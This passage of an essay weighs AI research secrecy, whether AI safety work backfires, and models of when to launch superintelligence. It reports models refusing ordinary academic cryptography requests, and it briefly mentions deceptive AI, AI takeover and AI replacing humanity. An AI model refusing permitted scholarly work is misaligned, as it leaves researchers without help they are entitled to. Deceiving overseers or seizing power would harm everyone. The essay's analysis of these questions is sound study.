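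Secrecy still caused problems. Soghoian (2026) complained in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the government had not said which encryption was weak and that the experts who could explain were staying quiet. He thought people were panicking, which is an expensive way to carry out a major upgrade. Before the joint statement, Knodel (2026) wrote in *How to Respond Not if but When* that responsible communication can sometimes mean waiting, and that a mathematical breakthrough does not necessarily break the encryption people use. They can both be right, because it makes sense to wait before revealing a method, but system owners still need to know whether to replace their systems this month or next year.

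The unilateralist's curse applied because at least two companies had made separate discoveries. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government of unexpectedly fast progress in this area. If each had a 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding to publish, the chance that at least one would was 27 percent. By telling the government and coordinating what they disclosed, they avoided leaving the decision to the most optimistic company.

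### Withholding a result and stopping the research

*NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) describes a *New York Times* report that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked the two companies weeks earlier to stop this research, not just keep it secret, and to leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The NSA both breaks codes and protects government communications. The joint statement did not mention a pause. VandeHei also reported a request to pause, but said it was unclear whether all the companies had complied.

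Reuters then reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused the work, according to *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026). Proposed rules could require researchers to hold security clearances and give the NSA a first look at their findings. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that on December 8 the agency disputed reports that it had requested a pause and said it was not slowing AI. The companies may have stopped without a formal order, but the public accounts do not establish what the agency asked for.

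Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research itself. She argues that people trust an encryption method because many experts have tried and failed to break it. Nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, so stopping legitimate research would not stop an adversary from finding the same weakness. The article discloses that her company sells encryption products. The joint statement cited her argument approvingly. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, similarly warned that limiting the search for weaknesses could leave the public and the government more exposed.

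The best reason for a pause is theft. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. If so, each new finding protects defenders but also creates something to steal. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that an adversary will find a certain weakness alone before people have switched to safer encryption, and a 10 percent chance that it would steal the finding from a company. The chance that the adversary gets it is then 20 percent if the company does no research and

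1 − (0.8 × 0.9) = 0.28

or 28 percent if it does. Research is worth the risk if knowing about the weakness lets defenders reduce the damage by more than 29 percent, since 0.28 × (1 − 0.29) is about 0.20. These figures are invented, but they show what the two sides need to estimate. Better security at the companies would lower the second probability and weaken the case for a pause. If an adversary is likely to find the weakness alone anyway, the case is weaker still.

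In *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, Mowshowitz (2026) remarked that the country had decided to pause AI research, "but only into cryptography". The blame asymmetry may partly explain this, since officials can easily picture a broken bank system and the people who would blame them for it. That the pause covers only cryptography is therefore only weak evidence that other AI research is less dangerous.

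Restricting research also affects people who never had the dangerous findings. In *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, the cryptographer Grubbs (2026) reports that leading models had begun to refuse ordinary academic requests from his colleagues, including some they would have helped with a few weeks earlier. While he was writing, Anthropic announced sweeping new limits on using its models for cryptography. Grubbs accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate but fears a catastrophe for public research, in which the NSA gains the control over academic cryptography that it has sought at various times for half a century. The switch to new encryption will eventually make the withheld findings mostly harmless, but a restriction on research has no such end, because people will also need to find weaknesses in the new encryption.

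## Whether AI safety work as a whole does harm

Withholding dangerous results does not help if successful safety research causes the harm. A company that hesitates to release an AI system with obvious faults may release it once researchers have fixed them. If the system has other faults that could still cause a catastrophe, the fixes may have made a catastrophe more likely. Some people who worry about AI risk suspect that AI safety work as a whole has this effect.

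### Safer systems and readier developers

A simple model separates the effect of safety research on a system from its effect on the people who decide whether to deploy it:

overall risk = chance of deployment × danger if deployed

Danger here means the chance of a catastrophe once the system is in use. Safety research lowers the danger but may make deployment more likely. It raises the overall risk if

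new chance of deployment ÷ old chance of deployment > old danger ÷ new danger

In the table, which uses invented figures, the research cuts the danger from 50 to 20 percent, a factor of 2.5.

| Situation | Chance of deployment | Danger if deployed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious developers, no safety research | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Cautious developers, research makes them slightly readier | 20% | 20% | 4% |
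| Cautious developers, research makes them much readier | 40% | 20% | 8% |
| Reckless developers, no safety research | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Reckless developers, research makes them certain to deploy | 100% | 20% | 20% |

If developers are cautious, the research does harm when it makes deployment four times as likely, but not when it makes it only twice as likely. If they are reckless, it can't do harm, because their chance of deploying the system is already 80 percent and can't rise much. Research this effective can raise the overall risk only if developers had less than a 40 percent chance of deploying the system without it. In the model, waiting also carries no risk. If a rival deploys an equally dangerous system in the meantime, one company reduces the risk less by waiting.

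Developers would bear only a small part of the loss from a catastrophe, so they might deploy a system that is still far too dangerous. Suppose a company will accept a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, while everyone else would accept at most 1 percent. Research that lowers the risk from 30 to 9 percent leaves the public worse off, because the company then releases a system it would otherwise have held back. The same research would benefit everyone if it lowered the risk to 0.5 percent. If making AI safe is very hard, modest progress may therefore be worse than none.

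Companies may also misjudge the danger. Nobody would buy a household robot that occasionally killed babies, so the manufacturer must fix that fault before selling any. After years of selling safe robots, it may expect a much more capable model to be safe too. That would be a mistake if the new model has an ability that changes the problem, such as recognising when someone is testing it.

A project's effect depends on who would have done it otherwise. Companies want to stop their chatbots making racist remarks, so an outsider who solves that problem mostly frees company staff for other work, including work on capabilities. Theoretical research on very advanced systems would help every developer but earn little for any of them, so companies are less likely to do it. Outsiders who do this research therefore add more, but they could also do more harm, because it might supply the last piece needed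 to make an unsafe system profitable.

### Problems that developers can see

Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, applied similar reasoning to the choice of research topics. A problem is legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to allow deployment until it is solved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so they may allow deployment anyway. For most AI companies, stopping a model from helping terrorists build biological weapons is a legible problem. Dai's *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025) lists problems including the need for AI to be good at philosophy before people rely on it for safety research, and the concentration of power that could follow if AIs coordinate much better than humans.

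Suppose a system has one legible and one illegible fault, each with an independent 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 36 percent, but developers see only the 20 percent from the legible fault. Fixing that fault lowers the true risk to 20 percent, but developers then see no risk at all. If this makes them more than 1.8 times as likely to deploy, the fix does net harm. Fixing the illegible fault reduces the risk by the same amount without making them more likely to deploy. Explaining the illegible fault to developers leaves the risk at 36 percent, but they now see all of it and have more reason to wait. Dai considers this "almost as good as solving it".

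Many readers doubted that developers would wait. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself MechaHitler. Another expected competition to push companies into deploying a system even if everyone could see a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. Dai replied that the argument still applies to whichever problems do delay deployment. That is correct, but it makes the argument much narrower, because solving a problem that wasn't delaying deployment doesn't speed it up. One reader thought this was true of the work of the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose move to Anthropic had prompted Dai's post. In this reader's view, without Carlsmith's help the document that sets out how Anthropic's models should behave would be worse, and dangerous AI would arrive just as soon.

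Another commenter distrusted any argument that people should avoid doing something good because others will respond badly. Dai answered that the usual case against capabilities research has the same form, since a more capable AI does harm only if somebody deploys it too early or fails to secure it. The commenter saw a difference of degree, because capabilities research builds the dangerous thing directly. Both points seem right. Anyone who counts other people's reactions against capabilities research should also count them against safety research, but there is no reason to assume the reactions are equally harmful. The commenter was more worried that work on legible problems makes the illegible ones worse, and gave RLHF as the main example.

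There were also practical objections to avoiding legible problems. A problem often becomes legible when researchers can reproduce it in a model and test remedies, so researchers who avoid legible problems could be abandoning them just as they become easier to solve. Work on a legible problem can also encourage caution, for instance by showing that defences against misuse keep failing.

Dai's argument could itself do harm. One reader reported caring slightly less about preventing AI-assisted chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks after reading it. If developers would not have waited for better protection against such attacks, any resulting drop in work on that protection would be a loss, because it would not delay deployment. Companies' records of which faults delayed which releases would help show how much safety research hastens deployment.

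### Eight ways to backfire

*A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* (Schmied, 2026) gives eight reasons to doubt that AI safety work does more good than harm. Bad regulation could increase the risk of war or authoritarian rule, and activism could turn people against the cause. Preventing an AI takeover could make a human takeover more likely, which might be worse. Attempts to control AIs could make them hostile, or could wrong them if their interests matter morally. Weak safety work could give people false reassurance, and a larger, more professional field could lose some of its integrity. Safety work could also speed up AI, as it may have done by contributing to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

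Schmied nevertheless thought it "maybe 60%" likely that the field has done more good than harm so far, and said this estimate could easily change. The list was meant to counter overconfidence, which can bias people towards action.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and now works at Anthropic, is even less confident about individual projects. In the July 2025 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, the host asked whether someone could be 60 percent sure their project would help, or only 51 percent. Karnofsky thought even 51 percent was too high and suggested "50+ε%", meaning barely above even. A method for detecting deceptive AI might draw people away from a better method, make them think they had solved the problem, or help a small group control its AIs well enough to seize power. He was judging effects over billions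 of years, and agreed that 60 percent was more reasonable for someone with a narrower aim.

When a project's possible benefit and harm are the same size, a 60 percent chance of benefit outweighs a 40 percent chance of harm unless harm counts more than 1.5 times as much as benefit. If the chance of benefit is only 51 percent, that threshold falls to 1.04. The lowest weight suggested by the vaccine experiments, about 1.3, would then lead to rejecting the project, even though it does more good than harm in expectation.

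AI safety work as a whole can be very likely to help even if each project is only slightly more likely to help than to harm. Suppose there are 10,000 independent projects with effects of equal size, each 51 percent likely to help. The chance that the helpful ones outnumber the harmful ones is about 98 percent. Karnofsky accepted this point when the host asked about doubling all safety work at once. But this reasoning requires the projects' effects to be largely independent, and the most serious arguments against the field concern effects that many projects share. If safety research in general makes developers more willing to deploy, adding more projects does not average that effect out.

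The list shows that safety work could do harm in many ways, but it can't show that the work does more harm than good. An equally long list of accidental benefits would be easy to write. A tactless researcher may turn an official against regulation, but a tactful one may win over someone who would have opposed it. Warnings about AI have inspired people to found AI companies, but also to work on making AI safe.

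Schmied's list of harms includes an entry on governance, where centralising control of AI raises the risk of authoritarian rule and decentralising it raises the risk of misuse. Both risks belong on the list, but each change also reduces the risk that the other increases. Someone who counted only the harms would have to oppose both changes, and so would fail the reversal test. The list is more useful for checking a particular project, provided that the person using it also asks whether each route to harm could lead to a benefit. For example, a funder worried that a new test will falsely reassure people should also ask how often it will alarm them for good reason.

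One reader doubted that weighing the known benefits and harms of safety work would reveal much about its overall effect, because even a complete list of them would be a tiny and biased sample of all the effects it will have.

### Cluelessness

Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. *Cluelessness* (Greaves 2016) illustrates it with someone who stops to help an old lady across the road. Like the drive to the supermarket in MacAskill and Mogensen's argument, stopping to help changes which people are born later, and the effects of their lives will almost certainly matter more than one safe crossing.

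It is tempting to assume that the unknown effects cancel out, but they need not. Suppose an act has *n* independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value. Ignoring whether the total is positive or negative, its average size is roughly

√(2*n* ÷ π) ≈ 0.8 × √*n*

Some of the effects always cancel, but the remainder grows with the number of effects, from 80 units for 10,000 effects to 800 units for a million. This easily exceeds the one unit of good that the helper intended.

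The helper can still make a sensible choice, because the unknown effects are as likely to be good as bad. Helping the woman could lead to an extra dictator in the 22nd century, but it is equally plausible that not helping her would. The unknown effects therefore add nothing to the expected value of either choice, and the helper can decide on the known benefit alone. Greaves considers this simple kind of cluelessness harmless.

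Complex cluelessness is more troubling. It arises when there are reasons to expect an act's indirect effects to be systematically good, different reasons to expect them to be systematically bad, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Greaves's example is giving away malaria nets. Saving children's lives changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. Being unable to settle the question does not justify giving each side a probability of exactly one half.

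AI safety work involves both simple and complex cluelessness. The possibility of annoying an official who later becomes important is close to a simple case, because the work was about as likely to please that official. The effect on deployment is a complex case, because there are specific reasons to think that safer-looking systems reach the market sooner, and different reasons to think that they do less damage there.

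Greaves explores the idea that people in complex cases should hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose reasonable estimates of a project's effect run from raising the risk of catastrophe by 0.0002 percentage points to lowering it by 0.0003. A liberal rule permits any choice unless some alternative is better on every estimate, so it permits both running and cancelling the project. A restrictive rule permits a choice only if no alternative is better on any estimate, so it permits neither. Not knowing whether the project does more good than harm is therefore not enough reason to cancel it. Greaves notes that many people respond to this kind of uncertainty by giving less to charity, although they don't believe that giving less is better. Researchers who give up safety work for this reason act as if they knew the effects of stopping.

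In the online post *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks*, MichaelStJules (2021) asked why safety work would reduce the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. An AI with a random goal would probably fill the universe with things that can't suffer, whereas an AI with nearly human values might create vast numbers of minds that can. A safety researcher, posting as steve2152, compared this to darts. The bullseye is a flourishing future, parts of the board are terrible, and missing the board scores zero. Safety work improves the player's aim, which could do harm if the player would otherwise miss. The researcher thought that developers would hit the board even without safety work, so better aim was worth having. MichaelStJules was not convinced that better aim would reduce suffering even then.

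The researcher also imagined two equally skilled teams with an hour to prepare for a new board game. One studies the rules, while the other throws them away and watches television. The team that studied may have learned some bad strategies, but it is still more likely to win. The example is a good reply to the view that planning is useless without feedback. It is a weaker reply to the deployment model, in which the preparation persuades the players to start the game early.

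They eventually agreed that some safety research is useful on some plausible views and harmless on all the others, while other research is useful on some views but harmful on others. They still disagreed about how much of the field belongs in each group. MichaelStJules quoted Luke Muehlhauser, then a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, who wrote that whenever he investigated an AI-related project he found it "nearly as likely to be net-negative as net-positive". Muehlhauser mostly funded new knowledge and training for future staff instead. The researcher replied that Muehlhauser worked mainly on governance, where projects with serious downsides are probably more common than in technical research.

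### The paralysis argument

Cluelessness is a much bigger problem for people who give harm extra weight. This is how MacAskill and Mogensen get from their enchanted dice to the conclusion that people should do as little as possible. Suppose an act's expected indirect benefits and harms are both equal to *H*. With a weight of *w* on harm, its value is

known benefit + *H* − (*w* × *H*) = known benefit − (*w* − 1) × *H*

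If *w* = 1, the indirect effects cancel out and only the known benefit matters. If *w* = 2 and *H* = 1,000 lives, the act is forbidden unless its known benefit exceeds 1,000 lives. *H* grows for as long as civilisation lasts, so almost no ordinary act would be permitted.

Doing nothing seems to avoid the penalty, because harms that a person allows receive less weight than harms they cause. One might reply that a person who does nothing also gives up the chance to bring about benefits. MacAskill and Mogensen answer with a case in which you have the only vial of a drug and can either save one person with it or let somebody else use it to save five. You should clearly let the five be saved, so a benefit does not count for more just because you bring it about yourself.

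The argument gives a laboratory no reason to cancel a particular project, because the staff would take other jobs and still disturb the traffic, with equally vast indirect effects. Even retreating to a bomb shelter in Utah would have indirect effects, since a person would first have to buy it, travel there and stock it. People who give extra weight to harms only when arguing against research are therefore applying it inconsistently.

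The philosopher James Lenman proposed ignoring effects that even a conscientious person could not foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that no single probability cutoff can separate these effects from the rest. If the chance that pressing a button kills one person is just low enough to ignore, the same chance of killing a million people is too high to ignore. A more flexible version of Lenman's rule would let researchers disregard their effect on traffic, but not a small chance of contributing to extinction.

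Another possibility is that harm brought about through other people's free choices doesn't count as harm one does. This would cover most side effects of safety research, because companies decide whether to race and deploy. MacAskill and Mogensen's arms trader is a counterexample, since selling weapons to a murderous dictator seems wrong even though the dictator does the killing. *Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* argues that people might blame the arms trader but don't blame every supplier whose goods made a murder possible. On this view, someone who publishes a general safety method is usually more like a distant supplier, while someone who builds a dangerous system for a reckless client is more like the trader. The supplier should still consider side effects but has no reason to give them extra weight.

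Another defence is that an act is permissible if it makes nobody's prospects worse. MacAskill and Mogensen object with the example of a town that buys an ambulance whose computer will run over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save a larger number of patients on board. The ambulance gives everybody in the town a better chance of survival, but MacAskill and Mogensen think it would be wrong to use it. Some people will disagree, since the ambulance is much like a vaccine that kills fewer children than the disease does. Anyone who would accept the ambulance can also accept research that might cause a catastrophe but lowers everyone's overall risk.

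Staying still can sometimes count as doing harm. If an earthquake throws you on top of somebody and you lie there until they suffocate, you have done harm rather than merely allowed it. If inaction were generally like this, the extra weight given to doing harm would apply to every option and favour none. MacAskill and Mogensen think such cases are exceptional. A company that leaves a harmful AI system running may be one of them, since it can hardly claim to be merely allowing the harm.

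They prefer to escape by aiming to improve the long-term future, which puts an act's intended benefits on the same scale as its unforeseen harms. This permits work on preventing extinction but very little else, since "your every motion must be at the service of posterity". Even safety research might not qualify. If harm counts twice as much as benefit, and the possible benefit and harm are the same size, a project needs at least a two-in-three chance of doing good. Schmied's 60 percent for the field is below that, and Karnofsky's figure for a single project is well below it.

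People who reject such a demanding morality have to revise the idea that harms deserve extra weight instead. They could keep the extra weight for foreseeable harm to particular people, and weigh harms and benefits equally when the effects are diffuse and long-term. A researcher would then refuse to test a dangerous system on users without their knowledge, even if the results would be valuable, but would judge a paper's effect on the race between AI companies by its expected benefits and harms.

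## The argument that delaying AI costs lives

Giving harm extra weight usually favours delay, but some people who want faster progress argue that delay itself kills. Marc Andreessen co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he wrote that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder".

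Andreessen's argument is omission bias in reverse, because he treats failing to save somebody as killing them, whereas respondents in the vaccine experiments gave extra weight to deaths the vaccine caused. If he also counted the deaths AI might cause, he would be giving harms and benefits equal weight, but the manifesto leaves those deaths out. Fortune (2023) asked about the lives AI could "just as theoretically end". Andreessen describes "existential risk" as one of the names for a six-decade campaign against technology, and calls the precautionary principle "deeply immoral".

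Even people who distinguish doing harm from allowing it would sometimes agree that blocking help is killing. If a rescuer throws a rope to a drowning man and a bystander cuts it, the bystander has killed him. A government that bans an effective drug is in much the same position. A laboratory that slows its own research is in a different position, because it withholds only its own help and others can still provide theirs.

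The accusation also depends on whether the life-saving technology exists. Andreessen lists car crashes among the causes of death that AI can fix, and Waymo's safety record supports him. But a cure for ageing is speculative, and so is an AI catastrophe.

### What a day of delay costs

About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, according to Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so one day's deaths are

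170,000 ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.00002, or 0.002 percent of the population

If successful AI ended all deaths the moment it arrived, delaying it by a year would result in about 62 million deaths that it would have prevented. In expectation, a 0.76 percentage point increase in extinction risk would cause as many deaths, so the delay would save lives on balance only if it cut the chance of extinction by more than that. For a delay of one day, the equivalent is 0.002 points.

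The safety project in the first section lowered the probability of catastrophe by one in a million on balance, which saves about 8,200 lives in expectation. About as many people die every 70 minutes. By these figures, if the project also delayed AI by an afternoon, it would cause more deaths than it prevented.

The same exchange rate applies to RLHF. Christiano and Habryka both counted the acceleration it caused as a harm, but on Andreessen's view it is a benefit. The four days implied by Christiano's guess would save 680,000 lives, and Habryka's 4 to 8 weeks would save about 5 to 10 million. The acceleration would be harmful on balance only if it raised the chance of extinction by more than 0.008 percentage points in the first case, or 0.06 to 0.12 percentage points in the second.

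Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who favours faster development, would accept a one-year delay that cut extinction risk by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one. Comparing expected deaths supports both judgments. Barnett says that nearly a billion people would die during the longer delay. At the present death rate the number is closer to 620 million, which equals the expected deaths from 7.6 percentage points of extinction risk, far more than the one point the delay would remove.

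The table relaxes the assumption that success ends all deaths at once. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it. The new figures are invented.

| Assumption | Extinction risk equal to a year's delay |
|---|---|
| Success ends all deaths at once | 0.76 points |
| Success prevents only 30 percent of deaths | 0.23 points |
| A year's delay in AI delays the treatments by only six months | 0.11 points |
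| Each person saved gains 10 years, while extinction costs the average person 40 | 0.03 points |

The figure would also be much lower if the only benefit were a cure for cancer. Transformer, a publication about AI, reports more than 188,000 cancer deaths a week. That is about 16 percent of all deaths, so a year's delay in a complete cure would equal 0.12 points.

The third row needs explanation because slow clinical trials do not by themselves make delaying AI less harmful. If treatments always reach patients ten years after the AI that discovers them, delaying the AI by a year still delays the treatments by a year. Delay does less harm only when something other than AI is holding the treatments up. For example, if hospitals could not test any more drugs next year than they already plan to, a year without better AI might harm patients very little.

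The last row takes into account that most people who die in an ordinary year are old. If a treatment would give them ten more years, each of them loses fewer years by dying than the average person killed in a catastrophe. But this difference almost disappears if AI gives everyone more than a thousand years, and much of the debate is about that possibility.

### How Bostrom gets to 97 percent

Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which considers only the interests of people who exist now, and asks when to launch superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He rejects the popular comparison with Russian roulette because a healthy player can decline to play, whereas everyone alive today will die without some medical breakthrough.

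His first model offers a choice between launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person has 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, rejuvenation treatments keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. Life expectancy is then roughly 1 ÷ 0.0007, or 1,400 years. If the launch fails, everybody dies immediately. With *x* as the probability of failure, launching raises life expectancy when

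(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97 percent if success gives people 1,400 years. If success gives them only 60 years, the limit is 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent.

The general formula also allows life to become better or worse:

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) ÷ (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

Here *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of life before and after. The formula has the same form as Jones's cutoff, with quality-adjusted life expectancy in place of welfare. If quality of life doubles, the limit rises from 97 to nearly 99 percent when people gain 1,400 years, and from 33 to 67 percent when they gain 60.

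The 97 percent limit depends on valuing a year in the distant future as much as next year. If people discount the future by 3 percent a year, 1,400 years of life expectancy are worth about 33 years today, and 40 years are worth about 18. The limit then falls to 44 percent.

Risk aversion makes less difference in the model. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them. He uses a typical degree of risk aversion from health economics research. Someone that averse to risk would refuse the coin flip, but if they didn't discount future years, they would still accept about a 93 percent risk of death for the chance to live 1,400 years instead of 40. Most people would surely refuse that too, which suggests that they are much more averse to risk than Bostrom assumes or that they care about things he leaves out of the model.

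### How long to wait

The choice between now and never is artificial, because people could launch later, after more safety research. Bostrom's second model assumes that the probability of failure starts at *p*₀ and falls by the same percentage every year. If *g* is that percentage, the continuous rate is *r* = −ln(1 − *g*). Life expectancy with a launch after *t* years is

(1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) ÷ *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)) ÷ *m*₁

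The first part is the time people can expect to live while waiting. The second multiplies the chance of surviving until the launch by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years it would then bring. The best waiting time is

*t* = (1 ÷ *r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. In other words, people should wait until the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*), and launch immediately if it is already lower.

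The table applies these formulas to a launch that would have a 50 percent chance of killing everyone today.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait | Risk at launch | Best wait with a 3 percent discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% | 29 years |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% | 15.3 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% | 11.3 years |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% | 7.8 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% | 3.9 years |
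| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% | 1.7 years |

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by only 1 percent a year, waiting a year reduces it to 49.5 percent, while 2.5 percent of people die. If the risk falls by 90 percent a year, a short wait removes nearly all of it. The longest waits make sense at intermediate rates, when safety research is fast enough to be worth waiting for but too slow to finish soon.

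Discounting usually lengthens the wait, because it reduces the value of the centuries people hope to gain much more than it reduces the loss from dying soon. But it shortens the wait if life after the launch would be much better, since impatient people want the better life to start sooner. For example, if life would be twice as good and the risk falls by 10 percent a year, an immediate launch is best at risks of up to 19 percent without discounting and up to 25 percent with a 3 percent discount rate.

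Bostrom's model makes waiting look more harmful than it is because it gives everyone the same constant risk of death. With 40 years of remaining life, that implies that 2.5 percent of people die every year. The actual figure is about 0.76 percent, because deaths are concentrated in old age and most people are not old. The first year of waiting therefore leads to less than a third as many deaths as in the model. If the risk of failure falls by 10 percent a year, launching immediately makes sense in the model only when that risk is at most 19 percent. Using the actual death rate lowers this limit to about 6 percent. The yearly loss of life from waiting would then rise as the people alive today grew older.

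More detailed versions of the model divide the wait into two phases. Before the technology for superintelligence exists, safety researchers can study only weaker systems. Once it exists, they can test the actual system and use it in their research, so Bostrom expects safety to improve very quickly for a few months and then more slowly. In many scenarios, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

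He also models safety tests that a dangerous system usually fails, but that cannot reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. The tests are useful only if the people in charge will wait when the results are bad.

A researcher who accepted all this would still have good reason to do safety research, because in the model each improvement in safety lets people launch earlier, at a lower risk, or both. The argument conflicts with policies that slow AI without making it much safer. Bostrom also warns that a pause could backfire, for example by becoming permanent or by moving development somewhere people are less careful. He says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

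### People who do not exist yet

On an impersonal view, people who might live in the future count as well. If humanity could otherwise last a billion years, a year's delay loses about a billionth of that time. The delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than one in a billion, or 0.0000001 percentage points. The threshold on the person-affecting view was 0.76 points, more than seven million times as large. Better estimates of death rates or the speed of safety research could never make up that difference, so whether delay is worthwhile depends largely on which view one takes.

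Bostrom himself made the best-known argument for the impersonal conclusion in a 2003 paper on "astronomical waste". He argued that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of losing a future that might contain vast numbers of people.

Barnett thinks supporters of delay are wrong to apply this reasoning to AI. An asteroid that killed everybody might leave the Earth without intelligent life, but AI systems that killed everybody would still be there, and could build a civilisation and spread through space. A strict utilitarian, who wants as much wellbeing as possible, whoever has it, should then ask how much less valuable that civilisation would be than a human one. Barnett argues that supporters of delay seldom try to answer this, so their case seems to rest on a preference for the human species. He compares replacement by AI to the way each human generation dies and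 makes room for the next, though he agrees that it would be a disaster for the people it killed.

Barnett accepts that someone could make a utilitarian case for delay, for instance by arguing that AIs would not be conscious or that misaligned AIs would cause great suffering, but he complains that few people have done so with much evidence. One critic replied that Barnett had not provided evidence either, and that calling the usual view speciesist merely shifts the burden of proof. Barnett answered that an AI civilisation could turn out better or worse than a human one, and that people should suspend judgment.

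The two possibilities are very unlikely to cancel exactly. If the AI civilisation is worth 99 percent as much as the human one, a year's delay is worthwhile as long as it lowers the chance of extinction by at least one in ten million, which is still a tiny amount. If the AI civilisation is worth more than the human one, the long-term argument for delay disappears. Greaves calls this kind of uncertainty complex cluelessness, and it doesn't show that the long-term effects are zero.

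Barnett's second argument for setting those effects aside is that nobody would start a war today for its expected benefits over the next billion years, and AI policy should meet the same standard. Supporters of delay would have to show that it permanently improves the future rather than just postponing a takeover that will happen anyway. This demand is reasonable, but it doesn't make the preference for human survival illegitimate. Most people aren't utilitarians, and they may care about what happens to humanity after they die.

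Even a modest concern for future people greatly changes Bostrom's results. One reader of the paper supposed that people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With an initial risk of 50 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait for purely self-interested people is 9.4 years. Giving up a tenth of their life expectancy would let them wait almost 20 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 19 to about 6 percent. A small loss of life expectancy allows a much safer launch because life expectancy changes slowly around the best launch date.

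In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom, a mathematician who has long written about AI risk, accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey defence, in which someone promotes a bold claim but retreats to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim is that humanity should hurry, and the modest one is that hurrying follows from a person-affecting view. Haggstrom holds Bostrom responsible for publishing the person-affecting half of his analysis first, since misaligned AI might arrive before the other half is published.

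Bostrom told other critics that he does not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, and was working out what one part of a more complex moral view implies. He added that governments give far less weight to people who might live thousands of years from now than to their own citizens. One critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to whether there are any. Both are right about how governments behave, but a model that gives future people no weight is still an extreme case. According to its title, the paper is about existing people, but many of them want humanity to continue.

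### Who gains, and who has agreed to the risk

A patient who chooses risky surgery endangers only their own life, but launching superintelligence would affect everyone, and people of different ages would want different launch dates. The table gives life expectancies for two people, using Bostrom's second model with an initial risk of 50 percent that falls by 10 percent a year.

| Person | Launch now | Launch in 15 years |
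|---|---|---|
| Old person with 8 years left on average | 700 years | 199 years |
| Child with 75 years left on average | 700 years | 1,042 years |

The old person would probably die before the later launch, while the child would probably live to see it and would face a much smaller risk. They could reasonably prefer different dates, but either date would impose a large loss on one of them for the other's benefit. The vaccine in Ritov and Baron's experiment was easier to justify because it lowered every child's risk of death.

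Bostrom acknowledges this conflict and notes that old, sick and poor people generally have more to gain from an early launch, so the best date moves earlier if society gives priority to the worst off. What he calls the "full cup" view would move it later. It holds that people have had a full life by about 70 and gain little from further years, so society should protect the young. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks old age looks unattractive mainly due to illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure.

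All these calculations assume that everyone gets the treatments. If only 1 percent of people do, average life expectancy after a successful launch is

0.01 × 1,400 + 0.99 × 40 = 53.6 years

The launch then raises the average as long as the risk is below 25 percent. But 99 percent of people would be taking that risk without gaining anything. One reader drew an even more disturbing case from a footnote where Bostrom says the probability of catastrophe can also stand for the expected share of people who die. A launch certain to kill 97 percent of humanity and give the other 3 percent 1,400 years each would then pass his test, because 3 percent of 1,400 is 42 years, slightly more than 40. Few people would accept that policy, although it raises average life expectancy.

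Other readers worried about outcomes worse than death. People who controlled a superintelligence could use it to dominate everyone else for centuries, and treatments that prevent death would then prolong the suffering. The models don't include such outcomes, since in them everyone who survives the launch lives well.

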